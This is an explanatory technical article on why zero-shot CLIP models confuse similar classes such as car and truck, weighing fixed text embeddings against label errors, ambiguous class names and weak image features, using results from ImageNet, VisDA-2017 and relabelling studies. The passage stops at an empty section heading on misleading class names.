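# Why zero-shot CLIP confuses similar classes: fixed text embeddings and variation within a class

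## How CLIP classifies an image with one text vector per class

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that matches pictures with text. OpenAI released it in 2021. One of its two encoders turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Researchers call these vectors embeddings. Training brings the embedding of a picture close to the embedding of a caption that fits it, so CLIP can sort pictures into classes given only the class names. In the example from OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, the user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and checks which phrase fits the picture better. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody has to collect labelled photos of the classes first.

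Zero-shot CLIP often confuses similar classes, such as car and truck. A common explanation is that CLIP represents each class by a single vector, fixed in advance, while images of that class vary widely, so the unusual ones end up closer to a similar class's vector. This explanation is plausible, but several other faults would produce the same errors, and to tell them apart, we need some detail about how the classifier works.

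### Training on pictures and captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Given an image, the model had to pick out which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts came with it.

The loss function, the quantity that training drives down, has hardly changed since. Mistral's *Clipstral*, a model from November 2026, still uses it, as *Clipstral* (2026) sets out. Written in terms of cosines, it is:

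$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma s_{ij})}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma s_{ji})}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{\log p_i + \log q_i}{2}$$

Here $B$ is the number of pairs in a training batch, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between the vector of picture $i$ and the vector of text $j$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the right text for picture $i$, out of all the texts in the batch, and $q_i$ is the probability it assigns to the right picture for text $i$. The learned number $\gamma$ sets how sharply a difference in cosine turns into a difference in probability, and its inverse is called the "temperature". The training is contrastive in the sense that a matching pair is scored relative to the wrong pairs in the same batch, not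 against a fixed target.

CLIP is trained without a list of classes. The word "truck" enters the training through captions, alongside whatever else people wrote about their pictures. Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Embracing Diversity* that a model of this kind is trained without information about which classes a later user will care about. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) also notes that a text often mentions only some of what is in the picture. The text encoder places "a photo of a truck" according to what it learned from captions in general, so there is no reason to expect that vector to sit at the centre of the vectors for all truck pictures.

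Some later models are trained with a different loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced SigLIP, which treats every picture–text pair as a separate yes-or-no question and so drops the comparison across the batch. This difference matters less for classification. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes how SigLIP users typically still compare the classes with one another, by computing a score for each class and turning the scores into probabilities that sum to one. SigLIP's score also contains a constant, which cancels out because it is the same for every class. "CLIP" often refers loosely to the whole family, and what follows applies to all of these models unless a particular one is named.

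### The zero-shot rule

To classify a picture $x$ among a given set of classes, the steps are these.

1. Put each class name into a prompt template, a sentence frame such as "a photo of a {class}".
2. Run each of these phrases through the text encoder and scale the resulting vector to length 1. This is the class vector, $w_c$.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder and scale its vector to length 1 as well. Call it $v$.
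4. Multiply $v$ with each class vector. Since all the vectors have length 1, the products are cosine similarities.
5. Multiply the similarities by $\gamma$ and apply the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities.
6. Choose the class with the highest probability.

As a formula:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\gamma\, v^{\top} w_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma\, v^{\top} w_j}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; v^{\top} w_c$$

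The second half leaves out $\gamma$ and the softmax because neither can change which class comes first, only how confident the answer looks. Their effect on confidence is large. In the code of OpenAI's *CLIP* repository, $\gamma$ is 100, so a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity becomes odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 0.05 becomes odds of nearly 150 to 1.

The invented scores below compare two pictures of trucks with three classes. The first picture shows an ordinary lorry and the second a small, low pickup.

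| Picture (invented values) | truck | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry, cosine similarity | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Lorry, probability | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Pickup, cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Pickup, probability | 26.5% | 72.1% | 1.3% |

The pickup's cosine similarity falls by 0.02 for "truck" and rises by 0.01 for "car", so the classifier labels it a car with apparent confidence. Gaps this small occur in practice. For one picture from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, the usage example in OpenAI's repository prints 65.31% for "snake" and 12.29% for "turtle". Inverting the softmax gives a cosine similarity gap of about 0.017 between the two classes.

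The outcome also depends on which classes are on the list. Without "car", CLIP gives the same pickup a probability of about 95% of being a truck, although its similarity to "truck" is no higher than before. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) states that CLIP misclassifies a picture only when the picture is more similar to some other class than to the right one, so CLIP can still be correct when the similarity to the right class is low.

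### Many templates, still one vector

The wording of the template affects the result, so practitioners usually combine several. For CLIP the usual number is 80, all written by hand, among them "a photo of a pear" and "a drawing of a pear". Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, use a shorter list of seven, which includes such oddities as "a {class name} in a video game". In either case the text encoder produces one vector per template, and the class vector is their average:

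$$w_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(t_k(c))$$

where $t_k(c)$ is the $k$-th template with the class name filled in, $g$ is the text encoder with its output scaled to length 1, and $K$ is the number of templates. This is a prompt ensemble.

When the text vectors from 80 templates are averaged, every template has the same weight for every picture, because multiplying a picture's vector with the average gives the same number as multiplying it with each of the 80 vectors and averaging the results. *AutoCLIP* (Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi, 2023) gives the example of a drawing of a car. The phrase "a drawing of a car" describes it better than the other phrases, but still has a weight of only one eightieth in a plain average.

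(There is a small technical wrinkle. The average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all coincide, and the more a class's phrases scatter, the shorter it gets. The standard procedure as Metzen and colleagues write it out uses the average as it is, which slightly lowers the scores of classes with scattered phrases. Volkov and colleagues take the cosine with the average, which removes the effect.)

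Metzen and colleagues call these averaged vectors "image-independent" because the picture plays no part in computing them. A user can therefore compute the class vectors once, store them and apply them to any number of pictures. The text encoder in effect supplies a linear classifier with one set of weights per class, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes.

### The claim

The explanation under test has two parts, and different authors stress different ones.

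CLIP confuses similar classes partly because their text vectors are close. *Dynamic Multimodal Prototype Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "laptop" and "desktop computer". The names share no word, but both refer to a form of computer, so their text vectors are close and a picture of either machine gets similar scores on both. "Sword lily" and "blackberry lily" share a word, and the plants belong to the same family. *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (2026) defines two classes as confusion neighbours if the cosine between their text vectors exceeds a set threshold.

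Close class vectors do not produce errors by themselves. If every truck picture scored 0.01 higher on "truck" than on "car", and every car picture the reverse, the classifier would never confuse them. Errors also require something that makes particular pictures score higher on the wrong class.

One fixed text vector cannot represent atypical instances well, meaning members of a class that look unlike most of the others. Moayeri and colleagues make this case most clearly. A pear may be whole, diced or puréed, on a table or in a bowl, and these pictures get quite different image embeddings, but the classifier compares all of them with the same "pear" vector. Similarly, an Arctic fox is white and thick-furred and looks more like a typical wolf than a typical fox, so its pictures fall nearer to the text vector for "wolf". They argue that averaging over templates worsens the problem because most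 of the phrases describe a typical member of the class.

Together, the two parts imply that errors should be concentrated in varied classes that also have a close neighbour. CLIP should rarely misclassify an image of puréed pears when the classes are pears, lorries and violins, but should do so much more often when apple sauce is also a class.

The claim that one fixed vector cannot follow the variation within a class can mean two things. It may mean that CLIP's vector is in the wrong place for some members of the class, which a better vector would fix. Or it may mean that no single vector would serve all the members. Only the second meaning is an objection to having one vector per class.

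### The rival explanations

A reasonable answer from CLIP may be counted as an error because the dataset's labels are wrong or overlap. For example, ImageNet, the standard test set with 1,000 classes, has separate classes for "space bar" and "computer keyboard", as Volkov and colleagues mention, but a photo of one usually shows the other.

The class names may be ambiguous or inaccurate. *From What to How* (2025) gives the example of "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (Parisot, Yang and McDonagh, 2023) found that "rickshaw" suited the pictures in a driving dataset's "tricycle" class better than the official name did.

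Alternatively, the image features may lack the needed detail, in which case no choice of text can help. *Logits DeConfusion with CLIP for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) attributes CLIP's difficulty in capturing fine-grained features to its pre-training method and data.

All of these explanations may apply to the same pair of classes, so it is useful to ask how much of the error each one accounts for.

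### How evidence can tell them apart

Counting errors per class shows which classes CLIP misclassifies most. This is a good check on overall accuracy, which can be high even when CLIP gets almost every image in some classes wrong. But error counts are little help in finding the cause, since each of the possible causes produces the same wrong label. Shao and colleagues propose a finer measure. For each class, they take the average similarity of its images to its own prompt and subtract their highest average similarity to any other prompt. A small or negative margin signals confusion. Because the margin is an average, however, it hides variation within the class. A class can have a large margin even if CLIP misclassifies all its unusual images.

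Having people re-check the image labels can show how many of CLIP's apparent errors are due to mistakes in the dataset. Volkov and colleagues use a cleaned version of ImageNet that leaves out images on which annotators disagreed, but they warn that the remaining images are probably easier to recognise. Some of the discarded images may well be atypical instances with correct labels. If so, the cleaning removes part of the effect that the one-vector explanation is meant to explain.

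Changing the class names while keeping the model and images fixed tests the effect of the names. An improvement is evidence against the stronger reading of the claim, because better vectors helped even though the classifier still has only one per class.

Typical and atypical members of a class share the same label and class vector, so any difference in accuracy between them has to come from the images. The cause could still be either a class vector in an unsuitable place or an image embedding without the necessary information. Moayeri and colleagues separate these explanations by keeping the image embeddings fixed and changing only the text, for example from "fox" to "Arctic fox". If the longer phrase picks out images that the shorter one misses, the image embeddings already contained the necessary information.

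The most direct way to test CLIP's image features is to build a classifier from the image embeddings of labelled example pictures, without using any text. If this classifier also fails to separate two classes, the problem probably lies in the features. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) describes such a failure, in which the embeddings of classroom pictures group by student and each group mixes all the engagement levels that the classifier should tell apart.

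If the classifier built from examples succeeds, its type helps show why the text vectors failed. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier gives a picture the most common label among the labelled pictures most similar to it. It has many reference points per class, so a puréed pear can match other puréed pears. A linear classifier has one weight vector per class, like zero-shot CLIP, plus a constant. If a linear classifier trained on image embeddings correctly classifies pictures that the text vectors get wrong, one vector per class was enough for those pictures, and the text encoder had put it in the wrong place. However, both types learn from the dataset's own labels, including their mistakes and peculiar conventions, which gives them an advantage over zero-shot CLIP unrelated to the number of vectors per class.

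Finally, researchers have tried to reduce the confusion by giving classes longer descriptions or several vectors each, and by adjusting the class vectors to a single image or a whole dataset. Each method also tests a diagnosis of the problem, but higher accuracy alone does not confirm that diagnosis. Adjusting the vectors to each image might help because it accommodates atypical images, or because it corrects a badly placed vector that could have been corrected just as easily once for all images. Distinguishing these explanations requires checking whether the gains fall on atypical images and whether a single better vector would have achieved as much.

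## Which classes CLIP gets wrong, with vehicles and bicycles as the main example

### The bottom of the ImageNet table

Shao and colleagues went through CLIP's ImageNet results class by class in 2023. With the image encoder ViT-B/16 and only the class name as text, CLIP labelled 64.06% of the pictures correctly, yet in ten of the 1,000 classes it did not get a single picture right. (ViT-B/16 is a mid-sized image encoder that cuts each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. ViT-L/14 is a larger one with slightly smaller squares.)

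Ten classes out of 1,000 can lower overall accuracy by one percentage point at most, so anyone who looks only at the overall figure will miss them. Shao and colleagues therefore also report worst-k accuracy, the mean accuracy over the $k$ classes with the lowest accuracy:

$$\text{Worst@}k = \frac{1}{k}\,\min_{|K|=k}\,\sum_{i \in K}\text{Acc}_i$$

Here $\text{Acc}_i$ is the share of class $i$'s pictures that CLIP labels correctly, and $K$ ranges over all sets of $k$ classes. If four classes have accuracies of 90%, 80%, 40% and 10%, the overall mean is 55%, worst-1 accuracy is 10% and worst-2 accuracy is 25%.

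These are some of their ImageNet results, in per cent:

| Encoder and text | Worst 10 | Worst 50 | Worst 100 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, class name only | 0.00 | 7.20 | 14.70 | 64.06 |
| ViT-B/16, "A photo of a {class}." | 3.20 | 13.28 | 20.88 | 66.75 |
| ViT-B/16, average of 80 templates | 1.20 | 11.96 | 21.32 | 68.22 |
| ViT-L/14, class name only | 0.60 | 11.20 | 21.26 | 71.57 |
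| ViT-L/14, "A photo of a {class}." | 2.80 | 17.36 | 26.42 | 73.47 |
| ViT-L/14, average of 80 templates | 3.20 | 19.52 | 29.64 | 75.35 |

With ViT-B/16, the 80 templates have the best overall accuracy but do worse than a single template on the worst ten and worst fifty classes. This would fit the complaint by Moayeri and colleagues that averaging over templates favours typical members of a class, but the evidence is thin. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so for the worst ten classes the difference between 3.2% and 1.2% is ten pictures out of 500. The worst ten classes may also differ between rows, because they are chosen separately for each row.

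With ViT-L/14 the effect disappears, and the 80 templates are slightly better on the worst classes as well. Ensembles also helped the worst classes in the 11 smaller datasets that Shao and colleagues tested, which range from car models and flowers to satellite images. With ViT-B/16, accuracy on the single worst class in these datasets averaged 5.84% with one template and 10.06% with an ensemble. Each ensemble used templates suited to its dataset, for example "a photo of a {class}, a type of aircraft".

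Unsuitable templates hurt the weak classes more. When Shao and colleagues pooled the templates from all the datasets and used them on ImageNet, overall accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 67.6%, but accuracy on the worst hundred classes fell from 21.3% to 18.0%. Their remedy, which gives more weight to better templates and adds descriptions for the weakest classes, raises accuracy on the worst ten classes to 5.2%.

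CLIP also does poorly on many classes besides the ten with 0% accuracy. With ViT-B/16 and 80 templates, its accuracy averages 21.3% on the worst hundred classes and about 73.4% on the other 900.

### Measuring how close the wrong class comes

The margin that Shao and colleagues propose, between a class's average similarity to its own text and to the closest wrong one, can be written like this:

$$m_i = a_{ii} - \max_{j \neq i} a_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{v \in V_i} v^{\top} w_j$$

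$V_i$ holds the embeddings of the $n_i$ pictures with label $i$, and $w_j$ is the class vector of class $j$, so $a_{ij}$ is the average cosine similarity between the two, and $m_i$ is the margin of class $i$. Here is a small example with four pictures of trucks:

| Picture (invented values) | truck | car | bus | CLIP's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | truck |
| Tanker | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 | truck |
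| Pickup | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | car |
| Delivery van | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | car |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.225 | |

The margin is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01, which is positive even though CLIP gets half the trucks wrong. If every truck picture had scored exactly 0.01 higher on "truck" than on "car", the margin would be the same but the accuracy would be 100%.

The margin also understates confusion when CLIP's wrong predictions are spread across several classes. Suppose the delivery van had scored 0.22 on "car" and 0.24 on "bus". CLIP would still get two of the four pictures wrong, but the average scores for "car" and "bus" would be 0.235 and 0.23, and the margin would rise to 0.015.

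Despite this, the margin is useful for comparing templates. Shao and colleagues tried more than 200 of them on eight datasets and found that the average margin of the worst tenth of classes was roughly proportional to the accuracy of the worst classes. Their remedy can't use true labels, so it groups the pictures by CLIP's predictions instead. This is a problem for the worst classes, which are the ones the remedy is meant to help. If CLIP gets no picture of a class right, every picture it assigns to that class belongs to another class, so the margin is averaged over the wrong pictures.

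### Cars, trucks and bicycles

The most useful per-class results for vehicles come from VisDA-2017, a dataset with 12 classes. Peng, Usman and colleagues (*VisDA*, 2017) built it to test how well models trained on computer-generated pictures perform on real ones. Zero-shot CLIP needs no training pictures, so only the real ones matter here. The usual test uses 55,388 crops from COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Each crop contains one labelled object and a margin around it.

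Singha, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *AD-CLIP*, report the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP on these crops for three image encoders, the two above and the older ResNet-101. The table gives their figures for the vehicle classes, in per cent, with averages calculated from their full results:

| Class | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 83.9 | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Motorcycle | 95.3 | 95.3 | 97.5 |
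| Train | 91.8 | 94.6 | 96.9 |
| Bus | 90.5 | 93.8 | 92.0 |
| Car | 73.5 | 76.7 | 69.2 |
| Truck | 63.3 | 60.5 | 69.1 |
| Average of car and truck | 68.4 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| Average of the other ten classes | 87.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

A better image encoder helps with most classes but barely helps with car and truck. From ResNet-101 to ViT-L/14, average accuracy rises by 5.5 points on the other ten classes and by less than one point on car and truck. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, truck gains 8.6 points and car loses 7.5. This would happen if the larger model had moved the boundary between the two classes, so that it labels more of the doubtful vehicles as trucks, without getting much better at telling them apart. The accuracies alone can't confirm this, because they don't show which wrong labels the cars and trucks received.

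Bicycles are a much milder case. Both ViT encoders recognise more than nine in ten, and even ResNet-101 gets 83.9% right.

### Where the errors go

The accuracies limit how often CLIP can confuse two classes. With ViT-B/16, CLIP gets 93.8% of the buses right, so it can mistake at most 6.2% of them for trucks. It gets 39.5% of the trucks wrong and could be mistaking many of those for buses. If CLIP often confuses the two, then it mostly mistakes trucks for buses. It can mistake at most 8.3% of the bicycles for motorcycles and at most 4.7% of the motorcycles for bicycles.

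A confusion matrix is a table that shows, for each true class, how often the model gave each label. On VisDA-2017, zero-shot CLIP labels some cars as buses or trucks, and some bicycles as motorcycles. The dataset has only one class for bicycles and one for motorcycles, so it can't show how CLIP handles mopeds or tandems.

Other models make similar mistakes on these pictures. *Semantic Bridging Domains* (2026) reports substantial confusion between bus and truck and between bicycle and motorcycle, though its model was adapted to VisDA-2017 and so is not zero-shot CLIP. The model also labelled 916 cars as persons. This may be because Peng and colleagues cropped the pictures with a margin of roughly half the object's height and width, which can easily include a driver or a pedestrian. The model may then have recognised a person who really was in the picture, rather than the labelled car.

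In *Closing the Confusion Loop*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress that confusion between two classes can run mostly in one direction. In their example, a model often mistakes trucks for buses but rarely the reverse, and they suggest unequal amounts of training data as a reason. They study conventional classifiers transferred to a new kind of image, but the limits described above could allow the same pattern in zero-shot CLIP.

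They also find likely confusions without labels. For each class, they average the model's probabilities over all pictures, giving more weight to pictures the model rates as likely to belong to that class. If the average for "truck" gives "bus" a probability above 1 divided by the number of classes (about 8.3% for VisDA-2017), they treat the pair as a candidate, and they keep only the strongest candidates if there are too many. This method detects pairs when the model splits its probability between them, so it would miss the error if the model gave pickups nearly 100% probability of being cars.

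### Finer classes of vehicle

CLIP has more trouble when the classes are more specific than car and truck. In *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), CLIP identified a car's model correctly only 21% of the time.

Li, Shang and Wei (2026), in *Bridging the Modality Gap in Roadside LiDAR*, had even worse results with text. They tested CLIP on 20 classes of vehicle at a truck scale on a southern Californian motorway, including pickups, tankers, car transporters and lorries with 20-, 40- and 53-foot containers. The text for each class was its name and a one-line description. The text embeddings of these fine-grained classes had cosine similarities above 0.89, and classification by text alone reached an F1 score of 0.019. (F1 combines two shares: how many of a class's members the model finds, and how many of the pictures it assigns to the class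 belong there. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among 20 equally common classes gives about 0.05.)

They then replaced each text vector with the average image embedding of 30 example pictures, and F1 rose to 0.62, a large improvement. This classifier still has one fixed vector per class, so the main fault for these pictures was where the text encoder had put the vectors. The text embeddings did contain some useful information. With up to about four examples per class, Li and colleagues got better results from a mixture of 80% image embedding and 20% text embedding than from the image embedding alone.

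However, Li and colleagues made these images from LiDAR scans, in which a laser measures distances to points on the vehicle's surface. They merged the scans of each passing vehicle into a side view in which brightness represents depth. Such images have no colour or surface texture and are probably very rare among the captioned pictures CLIP was trained on, so the text vectors might do much better with photographs of the same vehicles. The similarity of 0.89 is also inconclusive, because two vectors with that cosine are still about 27 degrees apart, far enough apart to easily allow the differences of 0.01 or 0.02 that often decide CLIP's answer.

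Some confusion remained even with 30 examples per class. The model mixed up 53-foot containers and enclosed vans on semi-trailers, which look alike from the side except for their length. If another vehicle blocks part of the scan, the length may be impossible to see, and changing the text would not fix that.

### Satellite images

Confusion between similar classes also occurs in satellite and aerial images. *DOFA-CLIP* (2025) introduces a CLIP-like model for such images and gives its confusion matrices on eight datasets. The model often confuses annual with permanent crops, mines with quarries, sparse with medium residential areas, and ships with harbours and ferry terminals. The paper notes that people would also find many of these classes hard to tell apart.

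Atypical members probably don't explain all of these confusions. "Mine" and "quarry" are nearly synonyms, the line between sparse and medium housing is a matter of convention, and a picture of a harbour usually has ships in it. The confusion between annual and permanent crops fits the one-vector explanation better, because fields of either kind can look very different depending on the crop and the season.

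### Newer models

Overall accuracy has improved since OpenAI's CLIP. Volkov and colleagues measured 77.01% on ImageNet for a CLIP model with ViT-L/14 and 85.01% for SigLIP 2, a model from 2025. Their results by class are still very uneven. For many classes, SigLIP 2 does 30 to 50 points better with labelled example pictures than with text, and for many others it does that much better with text. Volkov and colleagues don't report worst-k accuracy, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Shao and colleagues.

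The best wording also differs from class to class. Volkov and colleagues calculated that picking the best of eight templates for each class would raise SigLIP 2's accuracy to 89.96%, from about 85% with the average of all eight. This is an upper limit that a user could not achieve, since picking the templates requires the correct labels. Still, it suggests that a fair part of the model's errors depends on the text.

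### Why the counts don't reveal the cause

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between how often a class occurs in CLIP's training data and how accurately the model recognises it. It tested CLIP models trained on two public datasets of about 400 million pictures each. The rare classes are mostly specialised names from biology, such as "barn spider" and "gyromitra" (a kind of mushroom), and both models do well on some of them. Cars and trucks are common, so rarity is unlikely to explain CLIP's trouble with them.

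For trucks, there is a more telling comparison. Peng and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with no text encoder, on 70% of the COCO crops and tested it on the rest. Here is how it compares with zero-shot CLIP, in per cent:

| Class | AlexNet, trained on labelled crops | Zero-shot CLIP, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 83.2 | 91.7 |
| Bus | 83.1 | 93.8 |
| Car | 86.5 | 76.7 |
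| Truck | 65.4 | 60.5 |

AlexNet was trained on 38,772 labelled pictures, and truck was still its worst class by a wide margin. A misplaced text vector can't be the cause of those errors. AlexNet's last layer does have one set of weights per class, but training could adjust the image features to suit those weights, and zero-shot CLIP gets no such adjustment. AlexNet is the weaker model overall, since CLIP easily beats it on bicycles and buses, and a modern network with the same training would probably do better on trucks too.

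Peng and colleagues also trained and tested AlexNet on crops from YouTube videos, where it recognised 91.8% of the trucks. Frames from the same video often look alike, which may have made this test easier. Still, a gap of 26 points for the same class and the same type of network suggests that something about the COCO crops makes trucks hard to recognise. The cause could be the pictures, for instance if other vehicles hide part of the truck, or the labels, since annotators have to decide whether a pickup or a van is a car or a truck.

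On cars, by contrast, AlexNet scores about ten points higher than CLIP with ViT-B/16 and 17 points higher than CLIP with ViT-L/14. The crops and their labels can't fully explain this gap, because AlexNet was given the same ones. But AlexNet could learn from the labels how COCO's annotators distinguish cars from trucks, whereas CLIP had only the words "car" and "truck".

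## Errors that come from dataset labels and class names

Zero-shot CLIP is never trained on a dataset's labels, so it can't learn to repeat their mistakes and will usually be marked wrong when an image is mislabeled. ImageNet is the best dataset for measuring this because several teams have re-examined its 50,000 validation images.

### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

ImageNet's makers collected web images for entries in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of concepts, and paid crowd workers to check them. As Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, the workers only had to confirm that the named object was in the image. They did not see the other classes that might have fitted better.

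In their 2025 comparison of models, Volkov and colleagues cite a common estimate that about 20% of the validation labels have problems. The origin of this estimate is unclear. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, but *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives that study's error rate as just over 5.8%.

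A newer audit replaces the estimate with a count. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel the whole validation set, and called the result ReImageNet. About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class, and the original label is right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
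| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, but a different one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The second row matters almost as much as the wrong labels. CLIP can correctly identify an object in one of these images and still be marked wrong, because the original dataset allows only one label per image.

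This count is uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReImageNet with an earlier relabelling and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. In the earlier relabelling, 15.7% of the original labels are marked wrong.

### Classes that overlap

Some labels are wrong because the classes themselves are badly defined. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat and a tabby as a grey or tawny cat mottled with black, so many cats fit both. ImageNet's "tiger cat" images also include small wild cats and even tigers, which have a class of their own. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on the training images of these classes. Each column below covers the images with one ImageNet label and shows what share of them got each answer, in per cent:

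| OpenCLIP's answer | Labelled tabby | Labelled tiger cat | Labelled tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tabby" | 76.4 | 57.2 | 0.1 |
| "tiger cat" | 8.5 | 6.9 | 0 |
| "tiger" | 0 | 23.8 | 99.2 |
| Another class | 15.1 | 12.1 | 0.7 |

CLIP classifies tigers almost perfectly, so Kisel and colleagues take the 23.8% as an estimate of how many "tiger cats" are actually tigers. Anyone who trusted the labels would instead conclude that tiger cats vary enormously and that CLIP fails on nearly all of them.

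Laptops and notebooks are a clearer case of overlap, since people now use the two words interchangeably. OpenCLIP labelled 44.6% of the "laptop" images as notebooks and 35.8% as laptops. The text vectors of the two classes are probably very close, as the one-vector explanation would predict. But moving them apart would not help much if the images in both classes show the same kind of machine.

In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) reviewed ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes with ecologists and found that 11.5% are not clearly defined and 11.9% overlap with other classes.

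### Accuracy on cleaned and corrected labels

There are two ways to take label problems out of a test: drop the doubtful images, or relabel them. In 2025 Volkov and colleagues did the former, with a "cleaner" subset that keeps about 73% of the validation images. These are the accuracies of four models, in per cent:

| Model | All images, original labels | Cleaner subset |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 77.0 | 87.1 |
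| SigLIP | 83.0 | 91.9 |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) | 84.4 | 93.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0 | 92.9 |

SigLIP 2's error rate falls from 15% to about 7%, but some of that fall must come from the subset being easier, as Volkov and colleagues caution. If the cleaned labels barely change SigLIP 2's score on the images that stayed, its accuracy on the discarded ones would be roughly 64%. Some of the discarded images have wrong labels, some show crowded scenes and some show objects that are hard to recognise, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these problems.

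Relabelling keeps the hard images in the test. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 625 classes in 2026, leaving out most wild animals because telling the species apart takes expert knowledge. In almost 10% of the 31,250 images, the new labels did not include the original one, and 37.9% of the images had more than one label. On the new labels, the accuracy of the largest SigLIP 2 model rose from 84.1% to 87.1%, and SigLIP's rose from 82.4% to 86.5%. However, the scoring was generous, because a model got credit for naming any labelled object, and any answer counted as correct for the 4.3% of images without a valid label.

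ReImageNet covers all 1,000 classes and leaves the images without a valid label out of the scoring. The gains are a little smaller, again in per cent:

| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, one class and original label confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 84.9 | 87.9 | 92.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 93.6 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 86.7 | 89.0 | 94.2 |

So correct labels remove about a sixth of the largest model's errors, far fewer than results on the cleaner subset suggested. The true share is probably a bit higher, because the scoring treats near-synonyms such as laptop and notebook as the same class, and in the 625-class study it did so for the original labels as well. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, gains only 0.05 points, presumably because it learned the dataset's labeling patterns, including the errors.

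Under the new labels, the largest SigLIP 2 model still makes about 5,300 errors. Roughly 1,650 are on images with a single ImageNet class and a confirmed label, so they are hard to attribute to the dataset. Another 1,590 or so are on images whose one wrong label was replaced with one new label. The model's prediction matches the new label for only 43% of all images relabelled this way, so mislabelled images also seem to be harder to classify.

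The new labels may be wrong here too. In the 625-class study, Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck doubtful images where GPT-4o disagreed with the first relabelling. When the first relabelling had given an image a single label, the annotators rejected that label about half the time.

Wrong labels are especially common among images that a model repeatedly misclassifies. In Guo's test, CLIP with ViT-L/14 misclassified 3.3% of the validation images in every one of 324 crops, made at 36 zoom levels and nine positions. Of these images, 53.6% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. An atypical instance, such as a puréed pear, and an apple mislabelled as a pear both count as pears that CLIP fails to recognise, so researchers who look for atypical instances among CLIP's most persistent failures may find mostly label errors.

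### Organisms and artifacts

Peychev and colleagues automatically sorted the ImageNet errors of 962 models. Their program first sets aside answers that are acceptable because classes overlap or the image shows several objects. These answers, which are missing from the dataset's labels, account for up to 60% of a model's apparent errors, and for a larger share among artifacts than among organisms.

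Peychev and colleagues then check whether the model confused two fine-grained classes. They put similar classes into 161 groups, guided by whether an untrained person could reasonably mix them up. Such confusions explain up to 88% of the remaining errors on organisms and up to 50% on artifacts. Two other kinds of error are more common for artifacts. In one, the model names an object that often appears alongside the right one but isn't in the image. In the other, the image shows something that has no class in ImageNet, and the model picks the nearest available class.

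The program also has a category for "non-prototypical" members of a class, which sounds like a direct count of atypical instances. It isn't one. An error that fits several categories goes into the least serious, and fine-grained confusion ranks as less serious. If an unusual fox were labelled a wolf and the two classes shared a group, the program would file the error under fine-grained confusion. The non-prototypical examples also come from an expert panel that reviewed the mistakes of just two very accurate models, so the category probably misses many images that weaker models find unusual. (The same panel judged 298 of the 676 mistakes it reviewed to be correct answers, ambiguous cases or problems with the original label.)

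### Names that mislead the text encoder

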